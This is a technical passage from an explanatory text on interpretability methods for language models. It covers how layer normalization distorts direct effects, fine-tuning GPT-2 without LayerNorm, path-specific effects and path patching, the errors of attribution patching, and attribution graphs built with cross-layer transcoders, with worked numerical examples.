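In a real model, one component usually makes up a small part of the stream, so removing it changes the length only slightly. But a slight change of length rescales every logit. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied this effect by replacing the output of single attention heads with their output on unrelated text. Let S and S′ be the denominators before and after the replacement, and let D be the head's direct effect, its contribution to the correct token's logit with the denominator frozen. If no later layer responds to the replacement, the new logit is (S/S′)(logit + ΔD), so

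change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔD

In the example above, removing x₂ gives S/S′ = 5/3 and ΔD = 0 for the first output, so the change is (2/3) · 0.6 = 0.4, as in the table. In a more typical case, the logit might be 15, the head's contribution 0.5 and S/S′ 1.02. Removing the contribution then changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, less than half the drop of 0.5 predicted from the frozen terms.

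Rushing and Nanda studied one head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Replacing the head's output shrank the layer normalization denominator on 91% of these tokens. They suggest this happens because components often write in similar directions, so replacing one shortens the residual stream vector. Across many layers and models, the change in the denominator offset roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, though they call this figure an indication rather than a precise measurement. Zeroing the output of a head that supported the correct token sometimes raised that token's logit.

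Part of this may be an artifact of the intervention, because an ablated stream can have a length that no real input produces. Rushing and Nanda therefore suggest freezing the denominators during ablations, or avoiding ablation to zero.

But on ordinary text, some neurons affect the logits mainly through the denominator. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies entropy neurons, which have large output weights but barely affect the logits directly. They write to directions of the stream that the final matrix maps almost to zero. Suppose the two logits are the first two coordinates of the stream divided by its length. For the stream (3, 4, 0), they are 0.6 and 0.8. A neuron that adds 12 to the third coordinate raises the length from 5 to 13 and lowers the logits to 0.23 and 0.31. The ranking stays the same, but the gap between the logits shrinks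 from 0.2 to 0.08, so the model is less confident. With a frozen denominator, the neuron's contribution to both logits is zero.

Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss twice, once with the layer normalization denominator free to change and once with it frozen. For 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small, the two measurements did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons they differed substantially, and in some cases the change in loss with the denominator frozen was only a small fraction of the change with it free. Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in five model families, including LLaMA2 7B.

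Larger models also have coordinates that seem mainly to control the denominator. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found coordinates of the stream that stay very large for nearly all tokens in models such as Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3. The learned scales for these coordinates are tiny, for example 0.006 compared with an average of about 1. The coordinates therefore contribute little after normalization, but they shrink the other coordinates by increasing the denominator.

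Qiu and colleagues then trained 2-billion-parameter models, replacing normalization with a function that acts on each coordinate separately. Training diverged at the usual learning rate, and at the best rate the loss was 2.216, compared with 1.964 for the standard model. Adding learned gates that could rescale the vectors reduced the loss to 1.969. This suggests that the models need some way to rescale the vectors, which normalization provides.

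### Removing normalization from GPT-2

A model without normalization has no denominators to freeze. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, produced such a version of GPT-2 Small by replacing each denominator with a constant equal to its average over a few prompts. Unlike freezing, this changes the model's output. Replacing all the denominators at once broke the model irreparably, but replacing a few at a time, with training in between, worked.

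Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters:

1. Fine-tune the model normally for a short time.
2. Replace the denominator before the first MLP layer with its current average, train for some steps so that the loss recovers, and continue with the next MLP layer.
3. Do the same for the normalization that feeds the queries and keys in each layer, and then for the one that feeds the values.
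4. Replace the final normalization.

An extra loss term penalized differences in the stream's standard deviation across positions. Without this term, the method did not scale beyond the smallest model. The procedure took 300 to 800 training steps but was unstable, and some runs failed when gradients exploded.

Kanavalau and colleagues later replaced all the denominators together by gradually shifting weight from the normalized vector to a version with a constant scale. The table gives the loss on held-out web text for both methods. The models in the first column kept their normalization and received ordinary fine-tuning.

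| GPT-2 size | Normalization kept | All removed, Baroni and colleagues | All removed, Kanavalau and colleagues | All but the last removed, Kanavalau and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.069 | 3.058 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.772 | 2.755 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.623 | 2.628 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.531 | 2.514 |

Removing layer normalization increases the loss by at most 0.07. Heimersheim estimated that a loss increase of 0.05 is equivalent to shrinking GPT-2 Small from 117 to 93 million parameters. Baroni and colleagues found that longer fine-tuning did not eliminate the increase. Their XL model without normalization also failed badly on a few sequences from The Pile, a broader collection of text, which raised its average loss there to 130. After they filtered out sequences with tokens that never appear in the fine-tuning data, its loss was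 2.399, compared with 2.382 for the model that kept normalization.

The experiments show that a model can learn to manage without normalization, but the original model may still use it. Baroni and colleagues go further and conclude that normalization cannot play a substantial role in language modeling. Heimersheim similarly concluded from the smallest model that freezing denominators probably hides no important behavior. Yet without normalization, GPT-2 Medium lost the use of its entropy neurons. Averaging out the three main ones raised the original model's loss but had no effect on the modified version. The modified version was also overconfident, with the average entropy of its predictions falling from 2.86 to 2.53.

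Removal has also worked on a GPT-2-sized model with different attention and activation functions. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports that removing all 25 normalization layers raised the loss by only 0.009, although the extra training may have offset part of the increase. Kanavalau and colleagues removed normalization during the original training of models with up to 30 million parameters, which raised the loss by less than 2%. GPT-2 XL is the largest model in any of these experiments, and findings by Qiu and colleagues suggest removal could be harder in current large models.

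The final normalization is the hardest to remove. Without it, a model can reduce its loss on tokens it already predicts correctly just by increasing the norm of the residual stream, so the logits keep growing during training. Kanavalau and colleagues therefore prefer to keep it or to add a penalty that holds the norm fixed. But keeping it leaves the problem with direct effects unsolved, because each component's output must pass through this layer to reach the logits.

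### How much of the error comes from normalization

Direct logit attribution measures how much a component contributes to a logit by multiplying the component's output by the unembedding matrix, with the denominator of the final layer normalization held fixed. Baroni and colleagues compared this with the true direct effect for every attention head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They computed the true effect by subtracting the head's output from the final residual stream and recomputing the denominator.

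| Model | Average error, relative to the average true effect |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 49% |
| Fine-tuned with normalization | 58% |
| Normalization removed | 0% |

The 0% error was guaranteed, because the two calculations are the same without the division. In the original model, frozen contributions add up exactly to the logits, apart from constant bias terms, but when we use them to predict the effect of removing a head, the error is about half the size of that effect (49%).

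Even in the modified model, these effects cover only the last step to the logits. A head also influences later layers, and removing normalization did not make estimates of effects through those layers more accurate. Baroni and colleagues tested this with attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation with its value from another prompt. They compared the estimates with the true effects for the residual stream before each block of GPT-2 Small, using 480 prompts in which the model had to identify the right person's name. Interpretability researchers had expected normalization to be a major source of error, but removing it changed the accuracy by −0.026 on average across layers, with a standard deviation of 0.082.

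Normalization therefore causes all of the error for direct effects, because it is the only nonlinear step left. For effects that pass through later layers, the activation functions and the products in attention seem to be enough to spoil the estimates by themselves. This conclusion rests on one small model and one task, and fine-tuning may have changed how the rest of the model works.

It is compatible with the tests by Ali and colleagues, where freezing the denominators helped more than freezing the attention patterns, because those tests multiplied the gradient by the input itself. A normalization layer's Jacobian sends the direction of the layer's input to zero. Attribution patching multiplies the gradient by the difference between two activations, so it loses only the part of that difference parallel to the input.

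Freezing several quantities at once can greatly improve the estimates. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) modified the gradient in attribution patching by freezing the denominators, the attention patterns and the ratios in the activation functions. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, on a similar task with names, the correlation with the true effects rose from 0.006 to 0.956. The paper did not report how much of this improvement came from freezing the denominators alone, and the result of Baroni and colleagues suggests it may have been little.

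## The weight of a path and its causal effect

A path weight is a product of derivatives, so it describes how the output responds to a tiny change in the input. The causal effect of a path is the change in output when that path carries altered information and every other path carries its original information. In a linear system, multiplying the path weight by the change in the input gives the causal effect, and the effects of all the paths add up to the total effect. Both rules can fail in a nonlinear system.

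### Path analysis

In 1921, the geneticist Sewall Wright published a method for dividing the influence of one variable on another among the paths between them. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) discusses the classic case of a birth-control pill that may cause thrombosis (blood clots) but also prevents pregnancy, which can cause thrombosis too.

Suppose that the system is linear and that the pill directly raises a risk score by 3. It also prevents 0.5 pregnancies on average, and each pregnancy raises the score by 4. The indirect path has weight −0.5 · 4 = −2, so the total effect is 3 − 2 = 1. Among women who could not become pregnant, the pill would raise the score by 3, which is the weight of the direct path. *Dynamic path analysis* (2015) derives the same product of coefficients for clinical trials by isolating the effect that passes through one variable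 after another.

Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues note in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2015) that multiplying coefficients no longer works once variables interact. For example, if pregnancy changed how strongly the pill acts, the direct effect would have no single value.

### Path-specific effects

Pearl extended path effects to nonlinear systems by specifying which values each variable receives:

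1. Compute every variable with the cause at its reference value, x*.
2. Choose the edges that will carry the change.
3. Set the cause to its new value, x, and recompute the variables in order. Each one receives new values along the chosen edges and reference values along all the others.
4. Subtract the reference output from the new output.

Suppose x influences z, both influence w, and z and w influence the output y. To isolate the path x → z → w → y, we let w receive the new z but the old x, and let y receive the new w but the old z. The path-specific effect is

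f_Y(z*, f_W(f_Z(x), x*)) − y*

where z* and y* are the reference values and each f computes one variable from the variables that influence it. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) describes this as giving the cause one value for the chosen paths and another for the rest. The definition uses no derivatives, so it covers changes of any size.

### Why networks are easier to study than patients

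Medical researchers often can't measure path-specific effects, even with perfect experiments. In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) give the example of AZT, an AIDS drug that in their model can cause pneumonia. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and by changing whether a patient receives antibiotics. Suppose we want the effect of AZT when each patient gets the antibiotics they would have received without it. We then need to know whether the same patient would get pneumonia with AZT, to find the direct effect on survival, and without AZT, to find which antibiotics they would receive.

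Avin and colleagues call a variable a recanting witness if it has to take one value along one path and another value along a different path. Pneumonia is an example in a trial of the drug AZT. No patient can both take AZT and not take it, so if half of the patients in each arm get pneumonia, we can't tell from the trial whether AZT changes who gets it. Avin and colleagues proved that experiments cannot determine a path-specific effect when there is a recanting witness, unless we make further assumptions such as linearity. If there is no recanting witness, experiments are enough, provided no hidden factor influences two of the variables.

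A neural network doesn't have this problem because we can run it on any two inputs and store both values of every node. One forward pass gives the reference values, and a second gives the exact path-specific effect as Pearl defines it. Each new choice of edges needs another pass. One backward pass gives the total path weight through every edge, but no comparable shortcut gives the causal effects of all edges.

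### Path patching

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in 2022 to study how attention heads in GPT-2 Small affect one another. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, generalized it to any set of paths. A hypothesis names the paths that matter for a behavior, and the test alters all the others:

1. Draw the network as a computation graph.
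2. Wherever a node feeds several others, copy it and everything before it, so that each copy feeds only one node. The result is a tree with one copy of the input for each path.
3. Give the original input to the copies on important paths and a different input, such as another text from the dataset, to the rest.
4. Run the tree and compare its output with the original output. If the hypothesis is correct, they should be nearly the same.

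For a network of two residual blocks, the original function and the function computed by the tree are

G(x) = x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x))

G_T(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂ + f₁(x₃))

Setting all four copies to x gives G(x) again. The tree has a separate input for each path, but its output is not a sum of four functions of one copy each, because the output of f₂ depends jointly on x₂ and x₃.

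In the earlier nonlinear example, f₁(r) = 0.5r, f₂(r) = −0.2r², and the output at x = 1 is 1.05. We can set the copies to 0 one at a time and compare the results with the predictions from the path weights at x = 1.

| Path | Change predicted by path weight | Actual change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Past both blocks (x₀) | −1 | −1 |
| Through block 1 only (x₁) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Through block 2 only (x₂) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
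| Through both blocks (x₃) | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Sum of the four | −0.6 | −0.85 |
| All four copies changed together | | −1.05 |

The path weights are wrong for the two paths into block 2 because the slope of f₂ changes as its input falls. Even the actual changes don't add up to −1.05, because these two paths interact inside f₂.

### Testing an explanation of induction heads

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to test the standard account of induction heads, described earlier. They studied a two-layer, attention-only transformer with eight heads per layer. One first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, and two second-layer heads behaved like induction heads.

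The data were the first 300 tokens of 100,000 web texts that the model had not seen in training. As a baseline, the researchers altered every path through the two induction heads, which changed the loss on each token by an average of 0.702 in absolute value. They then kept only the paths named by a hypothesis and calculated

proportion explained = 1 − (average absolute change in loss) / (baseline change)

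The first three rows of the table each restrict one kind of input to the induction heads, and the others restrict all three.

| Paths kept | Proportion explained |
| --- | --- |
| Values: directly from the token to copy | 64.1% |
| Queries: directly from the current token | 48.7% |
| Keys: through the previous-token head | 53.3% |
| All three restrictions together | 28.2% |
| Also the same tokens' paths through other first-layer heads | 48.6% |
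| Also paths from a window of three recent tokens | 55.2% |
| Also paths that let one head recognize tokens likely to repeat | 73.5% |

The standard account was therefore very incomplete for this model. To find what it missed, the researchers looked at the tokens on which the altered model did worse. Many were names that had appeared earlier in the text, which suggested that one of the heads also copied tokens that tend to recur, whether or not the preceding token matched. The hypothesis with the three-token window explained 76% of the effect on tokens where induction helps, but only 46% on uncommon tokens that had appeared before. Adding paths for this other kind of copying raised the overall share explained to 73.5%.

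The first four rows show that effects do not add up here either. Applied separately, the three restrictions leave 36%, 51% and 47% of the effect unexplained, a total of 134%, but applied together they leave 72%. The measure averages absolute changes in loss, so it would not be perfectly additive even if the model were linear.

A hypothesis can also score 100% while omitting paths that contribute to the output. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a majority vote among identical components. With five voters, any three are enough to determine the result, so a hypothesis that names only three scores 100%. Two paths that cancel can also be unimportant as a pair, even though altering either one alone changes the output.

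The measured effect also depends on the replacement input. In another experiment, GPT-2 Small had to continue a prompt made up of "The organization estimates that", a number and a hyphen. It normally assigned a probability of 88.1% to the continuation being another number. Adding noise to the number as seen by one attention head reduced this to 82.5%, but substituting a different number reduced it only to 88.0%. The researchers suggest that the head helps recognize that the token is a number, which is still true after the substitution.

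### Why path effects do not add up

The simplest interaction involves two paths. Let x feed two nodes, a = x and b = x, and let the output be ab. When x rises from 0 to 1, so does the output.

| Value of a | Value of b | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If we start from x = 0 and change one path alone to its value at x = 1, the output stays the same, so each path gets an effect of 0. If we start from x = 1 and undo one path alone, the output falls by 1, so each path gets an effect of 1. The two effects add up to 0 in the first case and 2 in the second, but the total effect of changing x from 0 to 1 is 1. The gradient gives the same path effects, because both path weights are 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1.

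Pearl describes a drug that works only with aspirin and a patient who takes aspirin only when given the drug. The drug's direct effect is zero, because the patient takes no aspirin without treatment. If aspirin alone does nothing, the indirect effect is also zero, yet treatment cures the patient. Pearl proved that the total effect of a change equals its indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. In the product example, this gives 0 − (−1) = 1. In a linear system, reversing a change only reverses the sign of its effect, so the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

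We can restore additivity by giving the interaction its own term. The two paths then get 0 each, and the pair gets 1. But N paths can require a term for every subset, and measuring all the terms takes 2ᴺ runs. Three residual blocks give eight paths and require 256 runs, while five blocks give 32 paths and require more than four billion.

Measuring only pairs takes much less computation, but it omits interactions among three or more paths. For n components instead of paths, n Hessian-vector products should be enough to compute the leading pairwise terms, because each product gives one component's interactions with all the others. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimate that it would take on the order of n² products, each requiring a few backward passes.

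Another option is the Shapley value, which averages each path's effect over all the orders in which the paths can change. In the product example, it gives each path 1/2. Daniel and colleagues count the possible decompositions for a chain of n intermediate variables, each of which can affect all later ones. Such a chain has 2ⁿ paths, the same number as n residual blocks. Each order of the paths gives one decomposition, so there are (2ⁿ)! decompositions, or 24 for two variables and 40,320 for three. Sampling random orders avoids computing them all, but each sampled order still needs one run per path.

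Averaging path weights between two inputs, as Liu and colleagues do, takes far less computation than averaging over orders. Each point along the line needs one backward pass, and dynamic programming can then total the weights of all paths through any edge. This also gives 1/2 to each path in the product example, but the two averages can differ. If the output is a²b, averaging the weights gives 2/3 to a and 1/3 to b, while averaging over orders gives 1/2 to each. Neither average can be used to predict the result of changing one path.

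### Attribution patching

Activation patching replaces one component's activation, a, with its value on another prompt, a′, and measures how the output changes. This takes a forward pass for every component. Attribution patching estimates all these effects from a single gradient. In the notation of *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), the score is

(a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

where L is a measure of the output, such as the log-probability of the correct answer. The gradient is the path sum from the component to L, so one backward pass gives it for every component. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the whole procedure takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

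Edge attribution patching does the same for connections between components. It multiplies the change in the sending component's output by the gradient at the receiving component's input. This product sums over all the paths that start with that edge. GPT-2 Small has on the order of 10,000 edges between its components (*Beyond Patching*, 2026), so patching each one separately would take about that many forward passes.

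A similar calculation can follow a single path through several components. Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) start with a difference between two logits, such as those for "she" and "he", and multiply backward through the matrices of the attention heads on the path. They hold attention patterns fixed and replace MLP layers with first-order approximations. The resulting vector shows what information at the start of the path would favor one word over the other.

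All these scores are computed exactly, but they are only first-order estimates of an intervention's effect. They can be very inaccurate where the output has saturated. Suppose a component supplies an input of 10 to a sigmoid, which then outputs 0.99995. Replacing 10 with 0 lowers the output to 0.5, but attribution patching predicts a drop of only 0.0005 because the slope at 10 is so small.

A common remedy, EAP-IG, averages the gradient at several points between the two prompts' embeddings. This picks up slopes that the gradient at the original prompt misses. But all the edges change together from one point to the next, so the average doesn't generally equal the effect of changing one edge alone.

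### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang compared attribution patching with activation patching on 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. They averaged the error over the five components with the largest true effects and divided it by the range of the true effects. The result varied from 7% to 69%.

They traced most of the error to nonlinearities in the layers after the component, not to the component's own activation function. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it. This fits the earlier finding that removing normalization alone did not improve the estimates. They therefore added the second-order term, ½δᵀHδ, where δ = a′ − a and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the activation. They also tried dividing the change into five steps and correcting each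 one.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order correction | Correction in five steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, choosing a name | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, choosing a name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Pythia-410M, recalling a fact | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

In the third row, the change in activation was too large for a single second-order step, which made the estimate worse. The last row is harder to explain, because averaging the gradient over ten points between a and a′ still left an error of 63.9%, even though this average approaches the exact effect as the number of points grows. Either the output changes very abruptly between those points, or the comparison has some other source of error.

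Errors like these can change which components appear to belong to a circuit. In GPT-2, one head ranked seventh by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The second-order correction moved it up to 12th.

Averaging over many prompts does not necessarily reduce the error. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that errors for many components on the same prompt tend to have the same sign, and that a component's errors often recur across prompts. Corrections learned from exact measurements on other prompts reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on a factual task, but increased that error by 52% in one of the two models on a task with names.

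Zhang and colleagues also warn that accurate estimates for individual components don't guarantee that a circuit made from those components will be faithful. For the product ab, the correct separate effects of a and b can both be zero, so a circuit chosen by these effects would leave out everything that produces the output.

### Compensation after an ablation

Later parts of a network can compensate for a removed component. Suppose the output is a + ReLU(0.9 − a), where the ReLU term acts as a backup. At a = 1 the backup is off and the output is 1. Setting a to 0 turns the backup on, so the output falls only to 0.9. At a = 1, the direct path has weight 1 and the path through the backup has weight 0, so the path sum predicts a drop of 1, while the actual drop is 0.1.

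Path patching can separate the two parts of this response. Changing a on the direct path alone lowers the output by 1, and changing it on the backup path alone raises the output by 0.9. The first change measures how much the intact model relies on the component, and the sum of the two changes is the effect of removing it.

The results of Rushing and Nanda and of Kamath and colleagues, described earlier, suggest that in real models, normalization and the attention patterns of other heads can both compensate for altered heads.

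Softmax can produce this kind of compensation within a single head. Suppose a head attends to three positions with scores of 5, 5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. Its output is 0.997. Lowering either of the first two scores to 0 moves nearly all of that position's attention to the other, which has the same value, so the output falls by only 0.003. Lowering both reduces the output by 0.33, about 100 times as much. Zhang and Wang cite work by Edin and colleagues showing that this redistribution of attention systematically biases gradient-based estimates. In the example, the gradient predicts a drop of 0.008 for lowering either score to 0, so both the gradient and single ablations underestimate how much the head depends on the two positions together.

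## Path sums in circuit explanations of language models

Researchers who trace a language model's answer back to its prompt combine most of the methods described so far. They freeze some nonlinear steps, replace others with trained substitutes, add correction terms for the substitutes' errors, and sum over the remaining paths. The best-known result is the attribution graph. Ameisen and colleagues built these graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller 18-layer research model.

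### Transcoders and error nodes

A neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so a path through neurons can be impossible to interpret even if its weight is exact. A transcoder is a wide layer trained to produce an MLP layer's output from the same input with only a few of its units active at a time. These units are called features, and many respond to something a person can name, such as the word "digital" or a number ending in 6. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced a way to trace circuits through transcoders, using models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

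Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A feature's preactivation is the dot product of its encoder vector with the residual stream. Its activation equals the preactivation if that exceeds a learned threshold, and is zero otherwise. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, an average of 88 active features per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of 11.5%. The largest for Haiku has 30 million features, an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

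These errors add up across layers. When the researchers replaced every MLP layer of the 18-layer model with the transcoder's output, the most likely next token stayed the same on about 50% of prompts. They tested only prompts on which the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement is probably higher on ordinary text, which contains many easy tokens.

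The correction terms make the substitute match the original on a single prompt. Each term is the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's output at one layer and token position. It is a constant and becomes an error node, which has outgoing edges but no incoming ones. Adding these terms and freezing the attention patterns and denominators gives the local replacement model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the match is exact because the error nodes include whatever the transcoders fail to capture. Even a transcoder that always output zero would give an exact match, since the error nodes would then contain the whole MLP output.

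### One edge, many paths

An edge of the attribution graph is itself a path sum. If feature s has activation aₛ, its edge to feature t is

A(s → t) = aₛ · Σ (over layers ℓ that s writes to before t) dₛ,ℓᵀ J eₜ

where dₛ,ℓ is the vector that s writes at layer ℓ, eₜ is the encoder vector of t, and J carries a change in the stream from the place where s writes to the place where t reads. Ameisen and colleagues expand J as a sum over paths through attention heads and the residual stream, just as in an attention-only transformer with frozen patterns. The paths avoid the MLP layers because the features and error nodes already stand in for them.

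Suppose a feature f₁ has activation 2 and is at the same token position as the output logit. The direct path through the residual stream has weight 0.5. One head gives this position 25% of its attention and would contribute a weight of 4 at full attention. The edge from f₁ to the logit is then 2 · (0.5 + 0.25 · 4) = 3. If a change to the prompt lowered the attention to 10%, the edge would fall to 1.8, even if the activation stayed the same.

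With 12 heads per layer, two features ten layers apart would have 13¹⁰ (about 140 billion) routes between them, not counting token positions. One backward pass from the target adds up all of them and gives the edges from every source at once. A full graph needs one pass for each active feature, or nearly 900 passes for a ten-token prompt in the 18-layer model.

The values of the edges into a feature add up exactly to its preactivation, apart from constant biases. An active feature outputs its preactivation unchanged, so the logit is also an exact signed sum over paths through several features, as long as the same features stay active.

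### Influence as a random walk

Even short prompts can produce graphs with millions of edges, so the researchers rank the nodes by how strongly they influence the output. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total absolute input of the node it enters. Let A be the matrix of these shares, with a row for each receiving node. The influence matrix is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

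The k-th power of A sums over the paths with k edges. The graph has no cycles, so the series ends after finitely many terms and the inverse is exact.

An entry of B has a simple meaning. Start at the logit and walk backward, choosing each incoming edge with a probability equal to its share, until you reach a token or an error node. The influence of a node on the logit is the probability that the walk visits it. Take a graph with two features and one token:

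| Edge | Value | Share of the receiving node's input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| f₁ → logit | +3 | 0.75 |
| f₂ → logit | −1 | 0.25 |
| f₁ → f₂ | +2 | 0.5 |
| token → f₂ | +2 | 0.5 |
| token → f₁ | all of its input | 1 |

The walk reaches f₁ directly with probability 0.75 and through f₂ with probability 0.25 · 0.5 = 0.125, so the influence of f₁ is 0.875. The influence of f₂ is 0.25, and the token's influence is 1 because every walk ends there.

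The signed contribution of f₁ is smaller than its influence score suggests. f₁ adds 3 to the logit directly and supplies half the input of f₂, which lowers the logit by 1, so its signed contribution is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. The influence score is computed from absolute values, which give f₁ 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 out of a total of 4. If the edge from f₂ to the logit were −6, the two routes from f₁ would cancel, but the influence of f₁ would still be 3/9 + (6/9) · 0.5 ≈ 0.67.

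Dividing by the absolute input also hides cancellation inside a feature. If f₂ received +6 from f₁ and −2 from the token, its activation would still be 4. With the original edge of −1 from f₂ to the logit, f₁ would contribute −1.5 through f₂, which is more than f₂'s whole contribution of −1. But the score gives f₁ only 75% of f₂'s share.

The inverse gives the influence of every node on every other node. The backward recursion over semirings is enough to compute influence on the logit alone. If a graph includes several possible next tokens, Ameisen and colleagues average the influence scores for those tokens, weighting each score by the token's probability.

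### Pruning and unexplained influence

The same walk can be used to measure how much of the computation the features cover. The replacement score is the probability that the walk ends at a token instead of an error node. The completeness score is less strict. It is the average share of a node's input that comes from features and tokens, weighted by each node's influence.

If the +2 into f₂ came from an error node instead of the token, the walk would end at that error node with probability 0.125, so the replacement score would be 0.875. The completeness score would be (1 + 0.875 + 0.25 · 0.5)/(1 + 0.875 + 0.25) = 0.94. For one real prompt on the 18-layer model, the replacement score was 0.61 and the completeness score was 0.80 with a cross-layer transcoder. With per-layer transcoders, which write only to their own layer, the scores were 0.37 and 0.78.

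To prune a graph, Ameisen and colleagues keep the most influential nodes until these account for 80% of the total influence, then keep the edges that account for 98% of what remains. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and all but one in 500 edges. Removed nodes count as errors in the scores. On a prompt that asks for an acronym, the trade-off was

| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
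| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The diagrams in the paper are simpler still, because the researchers group similar features by hand and leave out parts they consider uninteresting. They chose not to measure how much of the behavior these diagrams explain.

For some prompts, the graph has little to prune. In one case, Haiku refused a request for malware disguised with odd spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had activated the features related to refusal.

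Features that stay inactive are missing from the graph. Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about known and unknown people and found "can't answer" features that are normally active but switch off when the model recognizes a name. To explain why a model invents an answer, one has to know what switched these features off, but the graph doesn't include them.

### What the interventions test

The local replacement model passes some tests by construction. It reproduces the original model's output, and the edges into each feature sum to that feature's pre-activation. Some intervention results are also guaranteed. To test an edge, Ameisen and colleagues change a feature's activation in the original model, write the altered contribution to the MLP outputs over a range of layers, and let the later layers respond while keeping the attention patterns frozen. If the range ends where the target feature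 reads from the residual stream, the direct effect on that feature must match the edge, because both come from the same linear calculation. The test is informative only about whether the change then spreads to further features and to the output as the graph predicts.

One such test used the sum 36 + 59, which Haiku computes correctly. The graph showed one group of features computing the last digit and another estimating the size of the sum. When the researchers reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the model output 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place while keeping the right tens digit. When they reversed the features for a number ending in 9, the expected output by the same logic was 92, but the model output 91. These results are better evidence that the two routes are separate than that the graph describes either route correctly in detail.

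The researchers also chose conditions that made effects easier to see. They usually altered groups of features, often set activations to negative multiples of their original values instead of zero, and reported the range of layers with the largest effect.

A more systematic test removed every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time. The influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the change in the second feature's activation. This is good evidence that influence identifies the right pairs of features, but it does not test the signs, because both quantities were absolute values. Influence also predicted effects on the output better than direct edges or activations did.

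Finally, Ameisen and colleagues compared the effects of the same change in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The agreement worsened steadily over further layers. Errors in the size of the changes grew especially fast, and faster with larger transcoders. The researchers suspect that the frozen denominators cause this, because they prevent the local replacement model from rescaling a growing change as the original can.

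In this comparison, features in the substitute can switch on and off, whereas a graph's edges are fixed. The blog post *One Nonlinearity Left* measured the additional gap between the graph and the substitute in a toy transcoder with eight layers and no attention. The predicted and actual changes had a cosine similarity of 0.997 after one layer but only 0.48 after six. Freezing the denominators raised the six-layer similarity only to 0.52, so most of the error came from features crossing their thresholds. A toy network can't show how large this effect is in a language model, but both gaps affect how well a graph predicts an intervention.

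### Circuits that skip a step

Cross-layer transcoders shorten the paths in a graph. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a path through seven Copenhagen features, and the cross-layer version merged these into features in the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues warn that the original model may use the longer chain, in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce one another.

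*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that a cross-layer transcoder can skip a step that the model is known to take. The researchers set the weights of a two-layer network by hand so that it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its inputs is true. The first layer computes the two XORs and the second combines them. The transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, but its second-layer features never activated. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly.

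Changing these features would not reveal the mistake. Switching off a feature that recognizes a true case removes the XOR values, so the real second layer outputs false, as the graph predicts. Only intervening on the XOR values themselves, after the first layer, shows that the second layer depends on them. A substitute can therefore match every output and pass a common kind of intervention test while showing the wrong sequence of steps.

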